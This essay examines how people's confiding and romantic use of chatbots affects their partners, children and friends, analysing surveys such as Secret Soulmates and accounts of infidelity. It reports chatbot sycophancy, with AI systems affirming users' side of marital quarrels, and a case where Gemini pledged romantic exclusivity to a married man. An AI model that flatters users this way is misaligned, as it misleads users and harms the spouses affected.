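# How intimate use of AI affects users' partners, children and friends

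## Who is affected, and how another person's AI use reaches them

Intimate AI use means using an AI system for romance, sex, friendship, emotional support or advice about close relationships. Researchers have mostly studied its effects on the user, such as whether it eases loneliness or creates dependence. But it may also help or harm the user's partner, children and friends, even if they never use the AI themselves. These effects raise questions for psychology, law and the companies that decide how chatbots should behave.

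Ruth and Colin, an invented couple, have been married for eleven years and have two children. Most nights, after Ruth has gone to bed, Colin spends half an hour typing to ChatGPT. He writes about work, about his father's illness and, after a bad evening, about Ruth. He doesn't flirt with it and has never given it a name, and if asked he would call it a tool.

ChatGPT, like Claude and Gemini, is a general assistant, a chatbot built for many tasks. For Colin it is also an AI companion, an AI system that a person treats as a friend, confidant or lover, whether or not it was sold for that purpose. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a companion by the companionship it provides, "regardless of its designer's intention". Ruth is an affected third party, a person who is affected by someone else's intimate AI use but has not taken part in it or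 agreed to it. The children are affected third parties too, if the habit changes anything for them.

### How common the use is

A May 2026 survey by Elon University in North Carolina gives a rough idea of the numbers in the United States. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of adult internet users had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven social, emotional or personal purposes. The polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 people to find 1,000 such users, then asked them the detailed questions.

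The 27% includes people who used AI for amusement, which was one of the seven purposes. In the question tables that Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title, 66% of the 1,000 had used AI to entertain themselves, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings and 9% for romantic chat. That means roughly one online adult in ten has used a chatbot for personal advice and one in forty has used one for romantic chat. Colin is a much more typical case than a man with an AI girlfriend. His choice of product is also typical, since 83% of the 1,000 had used ChatGPT, compared with 8% for Character.AI, a service built around invented characters.

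Much of this use concerns other people. Of those surveyed, 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships, and 39% had told it things they would not tell anyone else. One respondent wrote, "I can cry to it instead of bothering my husband". The husband may be relieved or feel shut out, but he wasn't asked because the survey went only to users.

### Three routes

Colin's nightly half hour can reach Ruth in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

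Colin's use of ChatGPT can change his attention and his expectations. Displacement is time, attention or confiding that goes to an AI system instead of a person. If Colin used to tell Ruth about his father and now tells ChatGPT, she has lost something, but if he used to spend that half hour watching television, she probably hasn't. A subtler effect is comparison, in which a person comes to seem less understanding or less rewarding after the user has grown used to an AI system. Colin may start to see Ruth this way because she is sometimes tired and has her own view of the argument about money, while the chatbot is available at midnight and has no stake in it.

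Colin can also act on what the system told him, or repeat it. In The Irish Times' *It's like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), a wife wrote that she now felt "very judged by AI" and that her husband seemed to love hearing that he was in the right. This is a second-hand report, an account of someone's AI use by a relative, partner or friend. Her husband's own account, a first-hand report, might well differ. What she describes resembles sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's views and conduct when a fair judge would not. Knox and colleagues define the term as flattery and agreement at odds with the truth or with the user's own long-term interests, but in a marital quarrel the person harmed may be the user's spouse instead. Among the Elon respondents, 35% said their bot at times agreed with them too much. Advice that reaches another person through the user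 can also do good. One respondent had described a troubled relationship to the chatbot and asked what he or she had done wrong.

A chatbot's tendency to flatter depends partly on its alignment target, the goals, values or rules its developers try to make it follow. If the target is only to leave Colin satisfied, it doesn't account for Ruth's side of the quarrel.

The remaining route is disclosure. When Colin explains the quarrel to the AI, he mentions the medication that Ruth began in the spring, and a company now holds a fact about her health that she never gave it. This can matter even if Colin's feelings and conduct towards her don't change. Chats can also reveal a user's secrets to a partner. Haupt (2026) reported for TIME, in *The New Relationship Minefield*, that people have begun to read their partners' chat histories and to find painful secrets there.

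Shorter sessions might give Ruth back some of Colin's attention, but they wouldn't affect the medical detail he has already typed. Deleting the conversation might help with that detail, but he would be just as convinced that he was right about the money.

### Harmed, wronged or merely displeased

When we say that Colin's chatbot harms Ruth, we are comparing her life with another life she might have had. Knox and colleagues say an AI companion harms its user or another person if that person is worse off overall than they would have been in at least one of two alternative worlds, one without the companion and one where someone had designed it more responsibly. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm because it compares what happened with an alternative that didn't happen.

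The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose, artificially, that we could score Ruth's year out of ten, and that it scores 6. Without the chatbot, Colin would have brooded and snapped at her, and the year would have scored 5. If the chatbot had occasionally asked him how the quarrel looked from her side, the year would have scored 8. Ruth is better off than she would be without the chatbot but worse off than she would be with a better one, so by this definition it harms her. A defender of the product can fairly object that it only did her less good than it might have. Knox and colleagues say that they do not count a failure to benefit as a harm, but their second comparison makes that distinction hard to maintain. Much depends on what "responsibly" means. Leaving out the question about Ruth's side harms her if a responsible designer would have included it, but it is odd to call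 the omission a harm if the question is only a pleasant extra. Applying the definition therefore requires a prior judgement about what designers owe to people like Ruth, and anyone who claims harm needs to state the alternative for the claim to be clear.

"Worse off overall" means that Ruth's gains are weighed against her losses, so her husband being calmer may make up for his talking less. Colin's gains don't offset her losses, because the definition does not let a benefit to one person cancel a harm to another.

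Being wronged is different from being harmed. Someone wrongs Ruth when he fails to give her something he owes her, such as a kept promise or an honest answer. If Colin had promised to tell nobody about the medication, he wrongs her by telling an AI about it, even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. He could also harm her without wronging her, for example if he thought hard, took sensible advice and honestly ended an unhappy marriage, leaving her much worse off for years. Knox and colleagues list deception as a harm in itself, so on their account a husband who lies to his wife about his AI use both wrongs and harms her, whatever follows from the lie.

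A partner may also simply be displeased. In 2026 the journalist Alessandra Ram wrote an essay for WIRED about what she called the "sad wives" of AI. Futurism's *Relationship Burnout* describes the essay alongside a TikTok joke in which a woman burns out at her laptop so that "her man" can run an AI startup that loses $30,000 a month. In the mildest version, a woman is bored because her husband works in AI and talks about it all through dinner. That alone hardly leaves her worse off overall, and he doesn't owe her any particular topic of conversation. If she is also paying the mortgage and putting the children to bed alone, she may well be harmed, and if he put their joint savings into the company without telling her, he has wronged her. She still isn't an affected third party in the sense at issue, because her husband builds AI systems or enthuses about them but doesn't confide in one, and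 a restaurant or law firm could strain a marriage in the same way.

### Consent without an account

Consent is permission given by someone who knows what they are permitting and is free to refuse. Colin gave something close to it when he accepted the terms of service, and he can still change his settings, delete a conversation or close the account. Ruth has no account, and no company asked her to accept anything. She can ask Colin to stop, but if he won't, her only way out is to leave him, which the children can't do.

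A user's partner may not know there is anything to object to. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of users, a 32-year-old man said he would not feel comfortable letting his family and friends know about his relationship with Replika, an app sold as a companion.

If Colin told her everything and she was content, she would have agreed, at least to what he told her. Her agreement that he may talk to a chatbot about his father would not extend to discussing her medication. Silence is not agreement either. The essay *AI Widows*, by a married person who has an AI companion, retells a conversation with a husband whose wife had formed a bond with an AI. He had raised it with her many times, but this had not helped him. The essay warns other users not to mistake a spouse's tolerance for acceptance, since it may be resignation, or a fear that "if they name their hurt, they will become the villain".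 This is one user's retelling of one husband's story, with the details deliberately blurred, so it can't show how often such things happen, but it does show why "my wife doesn't mind" is weak evidence when it comes from the user.

Ruth's lack of consent does not by itself show that Colin has wronged her. People have always complained about their spouses to friends, sisters and priests, and nobody thinks they need the spouse's permission first. A rule requiring it would do the most harm to people with controlling partners, who may most need someone to talk to. But because Ruth did not agree, she depends on Colin or the developer to take her interests into account.

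### What the families of drinkers and gamblers taught researchers

*The Drinker's Effect on the Social Environment* (Room, Ferris and colleagues, 2010) describes how alcohol surveys for decades interviewed one person per household and asked drinkers about the trouble their own drinking caused, instead of asking the people around them. A drinker might report that his wife had told him to cut down, and the researchers would score a mild problem without knowing what had led her to say it. Some economists left the family's losses out of the social cost of alcohol altogether, on the grounds that the household had "internalized" them. *The Burnout Concept as a Theoretical Framework for Investigating the Caregiving Impact* (Shishkova and Bocharov, 2022) describes how some theories of the 1950s attributed the distress of alcoholics' wives to the wives' own disturbed personalities, while later models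 treated relatives as people under strain.

Early studies of gamblers' relatives mostly used small groups who had sought help, a method likely to pick out the worst cases. Wenzel, Øren and Bakken (2008), in *Gambling problems in the family*, instead wrote to a random sample of Norwegians. They counted 2.0% as concerned relatives, defined as people who had noticed a close relative both spending more and more on gambling and lying about it. Dowling, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Affected Other Prevalence and Profiles*, used interviews in which 5,000 adults in Tasmania answered a single question about whether another person's gambling had personally affected them in the past year. About 5% said yes. Estimates from different countries range from 2% to 21%, largely because the survey questions differ in whom they include, what period they cover and how much impact they require.

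These surveys also distinguish between knowing someone with a problem and being harmed by it. In *Alcohol's harm to others in 2021*, Laslett, Room and colleagues (2023) first asked 2,574 Australians whether they had a heavy drinker in their lives, and 60% did. About 22% said the drinking of someone they knew had affected them negatively in the past year, and 6% said it had affected them a lot. Those affected then answered questions about 21 specific events, such as whether the drinker had failed to do something they were counting on or whether they had been unable to bring friends home.

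A survey about AI could follow nearly the same steps. It could ask whether anyone close to the respondent confides in a chatbot, whether this has affected the respondent, and whether specific things have happened, such as a partner quoting the chatbot in an argument or a private fact turning up in a chat log. It would also need to ask about good effects, which the alcohol surveys had little reason to do. Such a survey would still miss a good deal, because a wife can usually tell that her husband has been drinking but may have no idea what he types to a chatbot.

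Even a good survey of relatives would leave the question of cause open. Most such surveys are cross-sectional, meaning they collect data at a single point in time, so they can show that two things go together but not which causes the other. Dowling and colleagues found more symptoms of depression among people affected by someone's gambling, even after allowing for several other explanations. The gambling may have caused the depression, or depressed people may be more easily hurt by what those around them do.

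A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to conditions at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start and later differences between them can be attributed to the condition. It is also the nearest practical equivalent to the comparisons Knox and colleagues have in mind. A group with no chatbot stands in for the world without the companion, and a group with a redesigned chatbot stands in for the world where the companion is better. But researchers can't learn about Ruth's mood by measuring only Colin's, so they need a dyadic study, which collects data from both members of a couple or friendship. To find out how his half hour affects her, they would have to decide at random whether Colin gets the chatbot, and then ask Ruth, out of his hearing, how the month had gone.

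## Romantic AI use by people who already have a partner

Some people who are married or have a steady partner also have romances with chatbots. The fullest figures on them come from *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a US survey of 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30 who were in a committed dating relationship, engaged or married. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, a charity that promotes marriage, published the report in May 2026.

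The respondents came from online survey panels run by the data-collection company Qualtrics. The researchers set quotas so that the people they screened would resemble the country in sex, region and race. They also included questions to catch anyone who wasn't reading, and removed suspected bots and people who gave the same extreme answer throughout. But quotas can't make a sample typical in other respects, and people who fill in web surveys may well spend more time with chatbots than people who don't.

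The main question was whether respondents had ever chatted with a romantic AI companion "that acts like a committed romantic partner". They answered on a four-point scale from "never" to "often". About 15% chose "often", which the researchers call regular use, and another 34% had at least tried it. The scale didn't define "often". Based on other surveys, the researchers believe it means at least once a month, but one respondent may have meant every night and another a few times a year. Colin would presumably have answered "never", despite his nightly half hour. He uses ChatGPT, which was also the most common platform among the people with AI romances.

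| Did this "often" with an AI companion | Men | Women | Married people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted | 17.7% | 13.0% | 17.3% |
| Role-played romantically or sexually | 15.2% | 11.7% | 14.5% |
| Generated sexual content | 13.8% | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Masturbated while chatting | 12.3% | 5.9% | 10.9% |

Married respondents had higher rates than dating respondents on all four measures. All the respondents had partners, and the women's rates were not much lower than the men's. *Simulated Soulmates*, an article three of the researchers wrote about the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, says most readers will instead picture the typical user as a lonely single man.

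When asked why they used AI companions, 68% of the users agreed that the companions enhanced their human relationships, and 54% said that they at least sometimes replaced particular human relationships. If both figures describe the same users, at least 22% reported both effects. One person can experience both, since someone might stop confiding in a sister and feel calmer with a husband. Men were more likely than women to report each effect.

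In the body of the report, 88% of regular users said it was easier to talk to the AI about their feelings than to real people, 60% wished their partner behaved more like the AI, and 68% wished conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. In the executive summary, the same three figures are 68%, 50% and 56%. The summary may draw partly on a wider group of users, but it also attributes the first figure to people who chat regularly, so it is unclear which version of that figure is right. News coverage has used the lower set. Wishing one's partner were more like a chatbot resembles the comparison effect, but it could equally come from disappointment that began before the chatbot. Trials are better suited to separating the two explanations.

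### What the partners know

Thirty percent of regular users said their partner knew nothing about the AI companion, 11% said their partner was somewhat aware, and 14% said mostly aware. The remaining 45% or so said their partner knew everything. Users whose partner knew only part of it guessed, on average, that the partner knew about 37% of what went on.

One in seven partnered young adults frequently used romantic chatbots, whether openly or secretly. Only about one in twenty of the people surveyed were regular users whose partners did not know. Deseret News (2026) incorrectly gave one in seven as the share with a "secret and frequent" attachment to a chatbot.

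There is a similar slip with the 69% who thought it somewhat or extremely important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use. The summary presents this as a share of users in general, but the body presents it as a share of frequent users who were hiding their use. If "hiding" covers everyone who had told their partner less than the whole truth, the 69% amounts to about 38% of regular users. If it covers only those who had told their partner nothing, it amounts to about 21%.

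Willoughby and colleagues think this wish for secrecy contradicts how regular users expected their partners to react to learning about the AI. Half expected a good reaction and another 16% expected indifference. But regular users include many who had already told their partners and may have met no objection. Among users who hadn't fully disclosed, 52% expected disapproval and 34% expected the news to damage the relationship. Fear of a bad reaction therefore explains some of the secrecy, but perhaps not all of it. A partner is less likely to find a chat on a phone by accident than a folder of saved pictures, and 42% of regular users said that hiding their AI use took little or no effort. Only 32% thought it was bad to keep it from a partner.

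Willoughby told Deseret News that users tend to feel they are doing nothing wrong but wouldn't want a partner to read the transcript, because "it's going to feel and read as if I'm cheating on them". About a third of the whole sample counted AI companion use as cheating.

All of these figures are users' reports of what their partners know. The researchers interviewed no partners, so they couldn't check these reports. A partner the user thinks is unaware may have seen the notifications and kept quiet, and a partner the user thinks is fully informed may believe the app is for language practice.

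### What a 46% fall means

To see whether regular users had worse relationships, the researchers singled out people who both chatted often and role-played often. This group made up 9% of the sample, or about 220 people. The comparison group consisted of people who used AI companions less than that or not at all, so the chart's labels, "AI use" and "no AI use", are misleading.

Respondents rated their relationships on three scales. The satisfaction scale covered five aspects of the relationship, including physical intimacy and the quality of communication. A separate four-question scale measured communication with the partner. The stability scale had three questions, and such scales usually ask how often a person has thought the relationship was in trouble or considered ending it. The researchers divided the scores on each scale into high and not high, then estimated the chance of a high score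 for heavy users and for the others, adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

| Chance of a high score | Heavy users | Others | Difference | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 28.2% | 42.4% | 14.2 points lower | 46% lower |
| Communication | 73.9% | 82.4% | 8.5 points lower | 40% lower |
| Satisfaction | 56.9% | 49.3% | 7.6 points higher | 36% higher |

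The last column, which the report's text relies on, is based on odds. Odds are the number of people who have something divided by the number who don't, whereas a probability divides by everyone in the group. Of every 100 people in the comparison group, about 42.4 had a highly stable relationship and 57.6 did not, so the odds were 42.4 divided by 57.6, or 0.74. For heavy users they were 28.2 divided by 71.8, or 0.39. Dividing 0.39 by 0.74 gives an odds ratio of about 0.53, which is where the fall of roughly 46% comes from.

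Among heavy users, 28.2% had a highly stable relationship, compared with 42.4% of the comparison group. This gap of about 14 percentage points is large, and chance is unlikely to explain it, because the margin of error with about 220 heavy users is around six points either way. Willoughby and colleagues write that regular use "lowered this likelihood by 46%". Most readers will take likelihood to mean probability, but the probability was only about a third lower. A 46% drop would have put it at 23%.

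The wording is more misleading for communication. A 40% fall in probability would take 82.4% down to 49%, but nearly three-quarters of heavy users still reported high-quality communication. The odds were 4.7 in the comparison group and 2.8 among heavy users, a fall of about 40% in the odds but only about a tenth in probability. Odds and probability diverge most when an outcome is common. The same result could fairly be described as a rise of almost half in the share without good communication, from 17.6% to 26.1%.

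Heavy users were, however, more likely to be highly satisfied. The researchers call this increase slight, but at 7.6 points it is nearly as big as the fall in communication. Neither difference is very precise, because the group was so small.

### Satisfied but unstable

Relationship satisfaction and stability usually go together. *Predicting relationship quality with itself*, an analysis of survey answers from 2,000 Americans in relationships, reports that a single general factor captures most of the variation across 34 common measures. People who rate their relationship highly on one measure therefore tend to rate it highly on the rest.

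Willoughby and colleagues tested the satisfaction questions one at a time and found that heavy users were more satisfied only with physical intimacy. That one answer had raised their overall score. The researchers suggest that the AI produces a "fragile satisfaction" by soothing users after a quarrel, so that the couple never deals with the cause. But if that were the main reason, heavy users should also have been more satisfied with how they and their partners communicate, and they weren't.

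Heavy users' answers about sex suggest a simpler explanation. They reported more intercourse with their partners than other respondents did, as well as more masturbation and more pornography use. People with a strong interest in sex may seek it from several sources, including a chatbot, and may also have more of it at home, in which case the AI needn't have improved anything. Alternatively, role-play with a chatbot may have given some users ideas or confidence that they took back to their partners, or met a need that would otherwise have caused friction. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and a single positive result among five separate tests could also be partly luck.

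### Which came first

According to one heading in the summary, secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships". But the survey was cross-sectional, so the direction of cause and effect is unclear. The text below the heading includes this caveat, which matters more than the heading itself.

The survey's results could arise even if AI companions had no effect on anyone's relationship, as long as people in less stable relationships were more inclined to try them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 410 are in highly stable relationships and 590 are not. If 25 of the 410 and 65 of the 590 become heavy users, then 28% of the 90 heavy users are in highly stable relationships, compared with 42% of the other 910 people. These figures are almost exactly the same as the survey's.

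Both explanations could also be true, since an unhappy wife might turn to a chatbot and then find it harder to turn back to her husband. Or something else may cause both the AI use and the instability. Depression, for example, might lead someone both to seek out an AI and to doubt the relationship. In *Counterfeit Connections*, an Institute for Family Studies report on a 2025 survey of nearly 3,000 adults, Willoughby and Carroll reported that over half of the men who used AI for romance or sex were at risk of depression, almost double the rate among other men. *Secret Soulmates* did not adjust for depression, loneliness or how long the couple had been together.

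The researchers did not observe any break-ups, although the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* web page links AI romance with "an increased likelihood that couples will break up or divorce". Respondents rated their relationships on one day, and someone would have to contact them again to learn whether those relationships ended.

Both publishers have a stake in the subject. The Wheatley Institute's stated purpose includes fortifying the family and religion, and the Institute for Family Studies aims to strengthen marriage. The report starts calling AI romance "counterfeit" in the introduction, before presenting any results. This doesn't make the numbers false. The lead researchers are established scholars of relationships, and they published the finding on satisfaction even though it doesn't fit their argument well. Their outlook shows more in how they interpret the results, because they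 treat the rise in satisfaction as probably an illusion but accept the fall in stability as real.

### Why the counts disagree

Willoughby and colleagues compare their 15% with a survey by the polling firm Gallup, in which 10% of Americans aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. According to Fortune (2026), Benjamin Lira Luttges of the Wharton business school led that research. EMARKETER's *Gen Z Adults Tend to Use AI for Productivity* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,473 people in October 2025. Gallup asked about a specific role and period, so the answers are easier to interpret than "often". The survey also included single people, which rules out a direct comparison. Still, it is strange that the 15% is the higher figure, because using an AI "often" ought to be rarer than using one at least once in a month.

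The gap is wider with the survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, in which about one online adult in forty had used AI for romantic chat in six months. Including older adults lowers that figure, but it can't account for all of the difference. Among internet users under 30, 36% had used AI for at least one of the survey's seven social or personal purposes. For 15% of all young adults to have used it for romantic chat, about 42% of those young users would need to have done so, compared with 9% of such users across all ages. Young people in relationships would have to be very different from everyone else to close the gap.

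Careless answers may explain a little of it. If one respondent in twenty got past the checks and chose at random among the four options, that would add just over one percentage point to "often". The wording probably matters more. The Institute for Family Studies' *AI and Relationships* (2024) found that under 1% of unmarried young adults who weren't living with a partner already had an AI romantic partner. A few months later, in *Counterfeit Connections*, 31% of young men and 23% of young women said they had chatted with an AI boyfriend or girlfriend. Use is unlikely to have grown that much so quickly, but having an AI partner is a much bigger thing to admit to than having once tried a chat. *Secret Soulmates* blurs that distinction by citing the 2025 survey as evidence that one in four young adults had "some regular engagement" with an AI romance.

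Even the 2025 survey's overall figure, 19% of American adults, looks too high. The rates among people over 30 were 15% for men and 10% for women, so an average of 19% implies that nearly half the sample were young adults. The researchers had deliberately recruited 1,000 extra young people. People aged 18 to 30 make up only about a fifth of American adults, and correcting for that would lower the figure to about 15% or 16%. Even that seems too high. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) found in July 2025 that 16% of adults had ever used AI for companionship of any kind, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them had used it romantically.

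*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum of more than 27,000 members devoted to AI relationships. About 4.1% of the posts described an AI romance that a human partner knew about, and 0.7% described one that the user kept secret. Disclosed romances therefore outnumbered secret ones by roughly six to one, whereas in *Secret Soulmates* more than half of regular users had held something back.

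But these are percentages of posts, and they can't show how common either arrangement is. The 0.7% is about ten posts. Most of the others came from single people or didn't mention a human partner at all, and someone posting about a chatbot's new voice may have a partner without mentioning them. The researchers could collect only popular posts, from a forum that welcomes happy stories, and someone hiding an affair with an AI has a reason not to post. They also used a language model to sort the posts, and a second model's labels matched only moderately, which is a serious weakness when a category contains about ten posts.

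The forum is more useful for showing what such arrangements can be like. One woman wrote that her husband "is not jealous" and welcomed the AI because he had seen her change for the better. Another user's boyfriend said "out of nowhere" that he was no longer comfortable with her companion, Cipher, and she felt torn between the two. About 3.1% of posts described improved human relationships and 2.0% described damaged ones. *Technically Love* (2026), a later analysis of Reddit, also found that some posters blamed romantic AI use for disrupting relationships with partners and friends, while others praised the support it gave them.

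Gallup's 10% a month is the best of these figures for young adults in general, because it comes from a representative sample and a clear question, but it may be too high. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 74% of those surveyed had used a chatbot in the past month. If the 10% refers only to those users, the share of all young adults is closer to 7%. The only figure for young adults with partners is the 15%, which is probably too high.

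### Hearing from the other partner

As of late 2026, no published study of romantic AI use appears to have collected data from both partners in a couple, and no one seems to have repeated the *Secret Soulmates* survey. Newer work still focuses on users. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), researchers interviewed 16 people who had begun AI romances between the ages of 18 and 25, and 12 of them also kept diaries. Diaries can catch changes that a single questionnaire misses, but these gave only the users' perspective. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, describes research on AI romance as in its infancy and calls for evaluations that track users' human relationships over time.

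Secrecy makes it hard to study how people are affected by a partner's romantic use of AI. Asking a woman how she feels about her husband's AI girlfriend would tell her about it if she didn't already know. Researchers could instead ask both members of a couple the same general questions, separately and in confidence: whether they use AI for romance, how much their partner knows, and how the relationship is going. They could then compare the answers without revealing them to either partner, and follow up a year later to see which couples were still together. Couples in which someone had a lot to hide would probably be rare among those who agreed to take part.

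## When an AI romance counts as infidelity

About a third of the young adults surveyed for *Secret Soulmates* counted using an AI companion as cheating. People who disagree about this may have different ideas of what a chatbot is, or of what makes cheating wrong.

### What makes infidelity wrong

In *Why, and to What Extent, Is Sexual Infidelity Wrong?*, the philosopher Natasha McKeever (2020) imagines Sarah and Chloe, who are happy together and monogamous. At a conference in Rome, Sarah has sex with a woman she will never see again. She tells no one, her feelings for Chloe don't change, and Chloe never finds out. If Sarah has still done something wrong, it can't be because she caused Chloe pain.

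McKeever argues that infidelity is wrong when it breaks a commitment to exclusivity that has special significance in the relationship. On this agreement account, whether infidelity is wrong depends on what the couple committed to, so it isn't wrong in this way if they made no such commitment.

On a deception account, infidelity is wrong because one partner lies to the other, or withholds something the other is entitled to know. Chloe is wronged because her relationship isn't the one she thinks she has. But deception alone can't explain infidelity. A husband who hides his gambling debts deceives his wife without being unfaithful in the usual sense, and a husband who tells his wife about his affair is still unfaithful.

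Another view is that infidelity means giving away intimacy owed to a partner, such as affection, desire or confidences. This owed-intimacy account explains why people count some relationships without physical contact as emotional affairs. But it is hard to say what partners owe each other. Nobody owes a spouse sex, and few people think a wife must tell her husband every worry before she tells her sister. A more plausible version is that partners owe each other only some openness and a special place in each other's affections.

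### When the other party is not a person

Few couples have discussed chatbots, so on the agreement account, whether an AI romance is infidelity depends on what an older promise covers. The purpose of exclusivity is a better guide to this than the promise's literal wording, because promises usually cover more than they state. A promise to be with "nobody else", for example, literally rules out only people. McKeever (2017), in *Is the Requirement of Sexual Exclusivity Consistent with Romantic Love?*, rejects the idea that the risk of a partner "trading up" could justify demanding exclusivity. She thinks it can make sense if it supports the relationship and helps to set it apart from others. A married man who tells a chatbot every night that he loves only it has made his marriage less distinct from his other attachments, even though the chatbot can't pass on a disease or move in with anyone.

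Some couples want their prenuptial agreements to count AI relationships as infidelity. According to Kim (2026), in *My husband had an affair with something that isn't a person*, the head of the American service Hello Prenup keeps receiving requests for this. The couple would at least know what they had promised, however a court treated the clause.

On the deception account, it hardly matters whether the other party is a chatbot or a woman, because Colin could lie to Ruth about either just as easily.

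The owed-intimacy account is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether someone who declares love to a chatbot has given away any intimacy owed to a partner. Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that talking to a chatbot is a way of engaging with a fictional character, like reading a novel or playing a video game. If they are right, a wife may lose no more when her husband sends a chatbot tender messages than when he cries over a film.

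Some users' feelings don't fit that comparison well. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, De Ruiter (2026) interviewed 11 people twice each about an AI companion that mattered in their lives. Eight had a romance with it, and four of them were married to a human. De Ruiter was looking for what the philosopher Peter Strawson called reactive attitudes, the gratitude, resentment or love we feel towards someone whose good or ill will matters to us. The users had such feelings, but they tended to go back to regarding the AI as an object when problems arose. Some felt guilty about how they had treated it, which readers rarely feel about a heroine. The participants had volunteered because their companion was important to them, though, and casual users may be much closer to readers of fiction.

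An AI romance could count as infidelity even though the AI can't love anyone. If a man falls in love with a neighbour who ignores him, his wife may still have lost something.

### A boyfriend with the husband's approval

Denise Marigold, who studies relationships at a college affiliated with the University of Waterloo in Canada, created an AI boyfriend called Nate on Replika with the "approval" (her quotation marks) of her husband of 20 years. She chatted with Nate for a few weeks and analysed the conversations with a colleague. In *What My AI Boyfriend Taught Me* (Marigold and Logel, 2026), they say that he charmed them both. When Marigold mentioned going out for ice cream with a friend, he replied, "Oh hell yes!" He took her side against a difficult co-worker and never changed the subject.

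Her husband has little to complain about under any of the three accounts. She broke no agreement, hid nothing about the project and, as far as the article shows, didn't deprive him of anything that was his. She also had a professional reason for taking part, and a colleague was reading the messages. Marigold and Logel worry that such relationships are one-sided, which is a different objection from infidelity.

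But her husband agreed before either of them knew how appealing Nate would be. If she had kept the subscription after the study and begun telling Nate about the marriage, the husband's original agreement probably would not have covered it. *Meet 'AI-Poly,' the Dating Trend* (Fike, 2026) describes couples who welcome an AI companion into their relationship. Their agreement can make the romance compatible with fidelity, but they may also need to renew it as the romance changes.

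### A secret confidant

*He's in love with his chat and she's in love with hers* (Lev-Adler, 2026) describes a patient of the Israeli therapist Shira Sobol who tells a chatbot every evening what she did and felt that day. The woman also keeps a record of how her husband behaves towards her.

Suppose he knows nothing about it and the conversations contain no romance or sex. She hasn't broken an ordinary promise of exclusivity. Whether she deceives him depends on what she does when the subject comes up. People don't have to report every conversation, but if he asks what she is typing and she says it's a shopping list, she has lied. On the owed-intimacy account, it also matters whether she still talks to him. If he bullies her, she may have a good reason to keep a record and keep it secret.

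The psychologist Rachel Needle told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that venting to a chatbot after a stressful day is unlikely to bother most partners. She said that staying up late to confide in it instead of in one's partner, or hiding the conversations, might border on betrayal for some. She seems right about how partners would feel, but the two behaviours are wrong for different reasons, if they are wrong at all. Talking to ChatGPT for half an hour isn't infidelity merely because one's partner is asleep.

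### "Just role-play"

On 21 July 2026 a woman posted on a South Korean careers forum that her husband was having an affair with Gemini, Google's chatbot. Kwon (2026) gives the fullest account, in *My husband had an affair with something that isn't human*. The husband had stopped talking to her after work, changed his phone's password and begun turning off the screen whenever she came near. While he slept, she unlocked the phone with his fingerprint. She found nothing in his messages, but in Gemini she saw that he had named the chatbot Jeongmin, asked it for pictures of itself and told it that it alone made his heart race. He wrote that he stayed with his wife only out of long attachment, and that he hoped one day to give Jeongmin a robot body so they could spend their lives together. Gemini replied that it would wait for him alone.

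When she woke him, he said she was making a fuss over a bit of role-play, and locked himself in another room. Kim notes that people online disputed whether the story was true. Even if it was invented, it is just as useful for testing a definition of infidelity, but it isn't evidence of what Korean husbands do.

His defence has some merit, since actors declare love to people they aren't married to and nobody calls it adultery. But an audience knows it is watching a play, and an actor's lines aren't usually about his actual wife. According to the University of Warsaw, the philosopher Emilia Kaczmarek distinguishes knowingly engaging with fiction from deceiving oneself about a chatbot's affection, and argues that even self-deception isn't necessarily morally wrong. Either could be true of this husband, and he may not have known how much of it he meant.

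His wife has a complaint whether or not she finds out, because he concealed the conversations and, if her account is accurate, withdrew from her while he was having them. The case is closer on the agreement account, because it depends on whether play-acting breaks a promise of exclusivity. Exclusivity is often part of the play. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, marks a companion as unsafe if it expresses love for anyone but its user, and in one example GPT-4o mini fails by admitting to feelings for a third character. A married user who plays at being in an exclusive couple is pretending to give the AI the exclusivity he promised his wife. But people play at murder in video games without hurting anyone. If the husband really regarded it all as a story, he may have kept his promise, although he still broke his wife's trust.

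The most popular reply to the post advised the wife to log in while her husband slept and give Gemini a standing instruction to repair the marriage without letting him notice. Doing so would also have been deceptive, and more manipulative than his deception.

### A companion modelled on someone real

Suppose Colin gives an AI companion the name, looks and manner of Anna, a colleague, and has a romance with it. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of AI romance, includes interview questions about whether the user's AI partner is based on a real person and whether the user's feelings towards that person have since changed.

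Colin can no longer say that no other woman is involved. He hasn't had an affair with Anna, who knows nothing about the AI romance, and in some ways he has only written down a fantasy. But the AI replies to him, remembers what he said and gives him practice at courting her. If he then starts finding reasons to have lunch with Anna, the romance has become preparation for an ordinary affair. If he doesn't, then under the agreement account it would be much like other fantasies, which most couples don't promise to give up. The stronger charge is deception, because "It's a story app" would be a true answer to Ruth's question but would leave out what she would most want to know. Anna may also have grounds to complain about the use of her likeness.

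### What people count as cheating

The best-known figures come from a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 single Americans aged 18 to 91. The Kinsey Institute, a sex research centre at Indiana University, ran it with the website DatingAdvice.com, and the results came out as a web release with a short note on method. Mendelson's *What Infidelity Looks Like In Modern Relationships* (2025) reported them on the blog of Justin Lehmiller, who co-led the study. VICE's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners—With AI* added some of the figures on AI.

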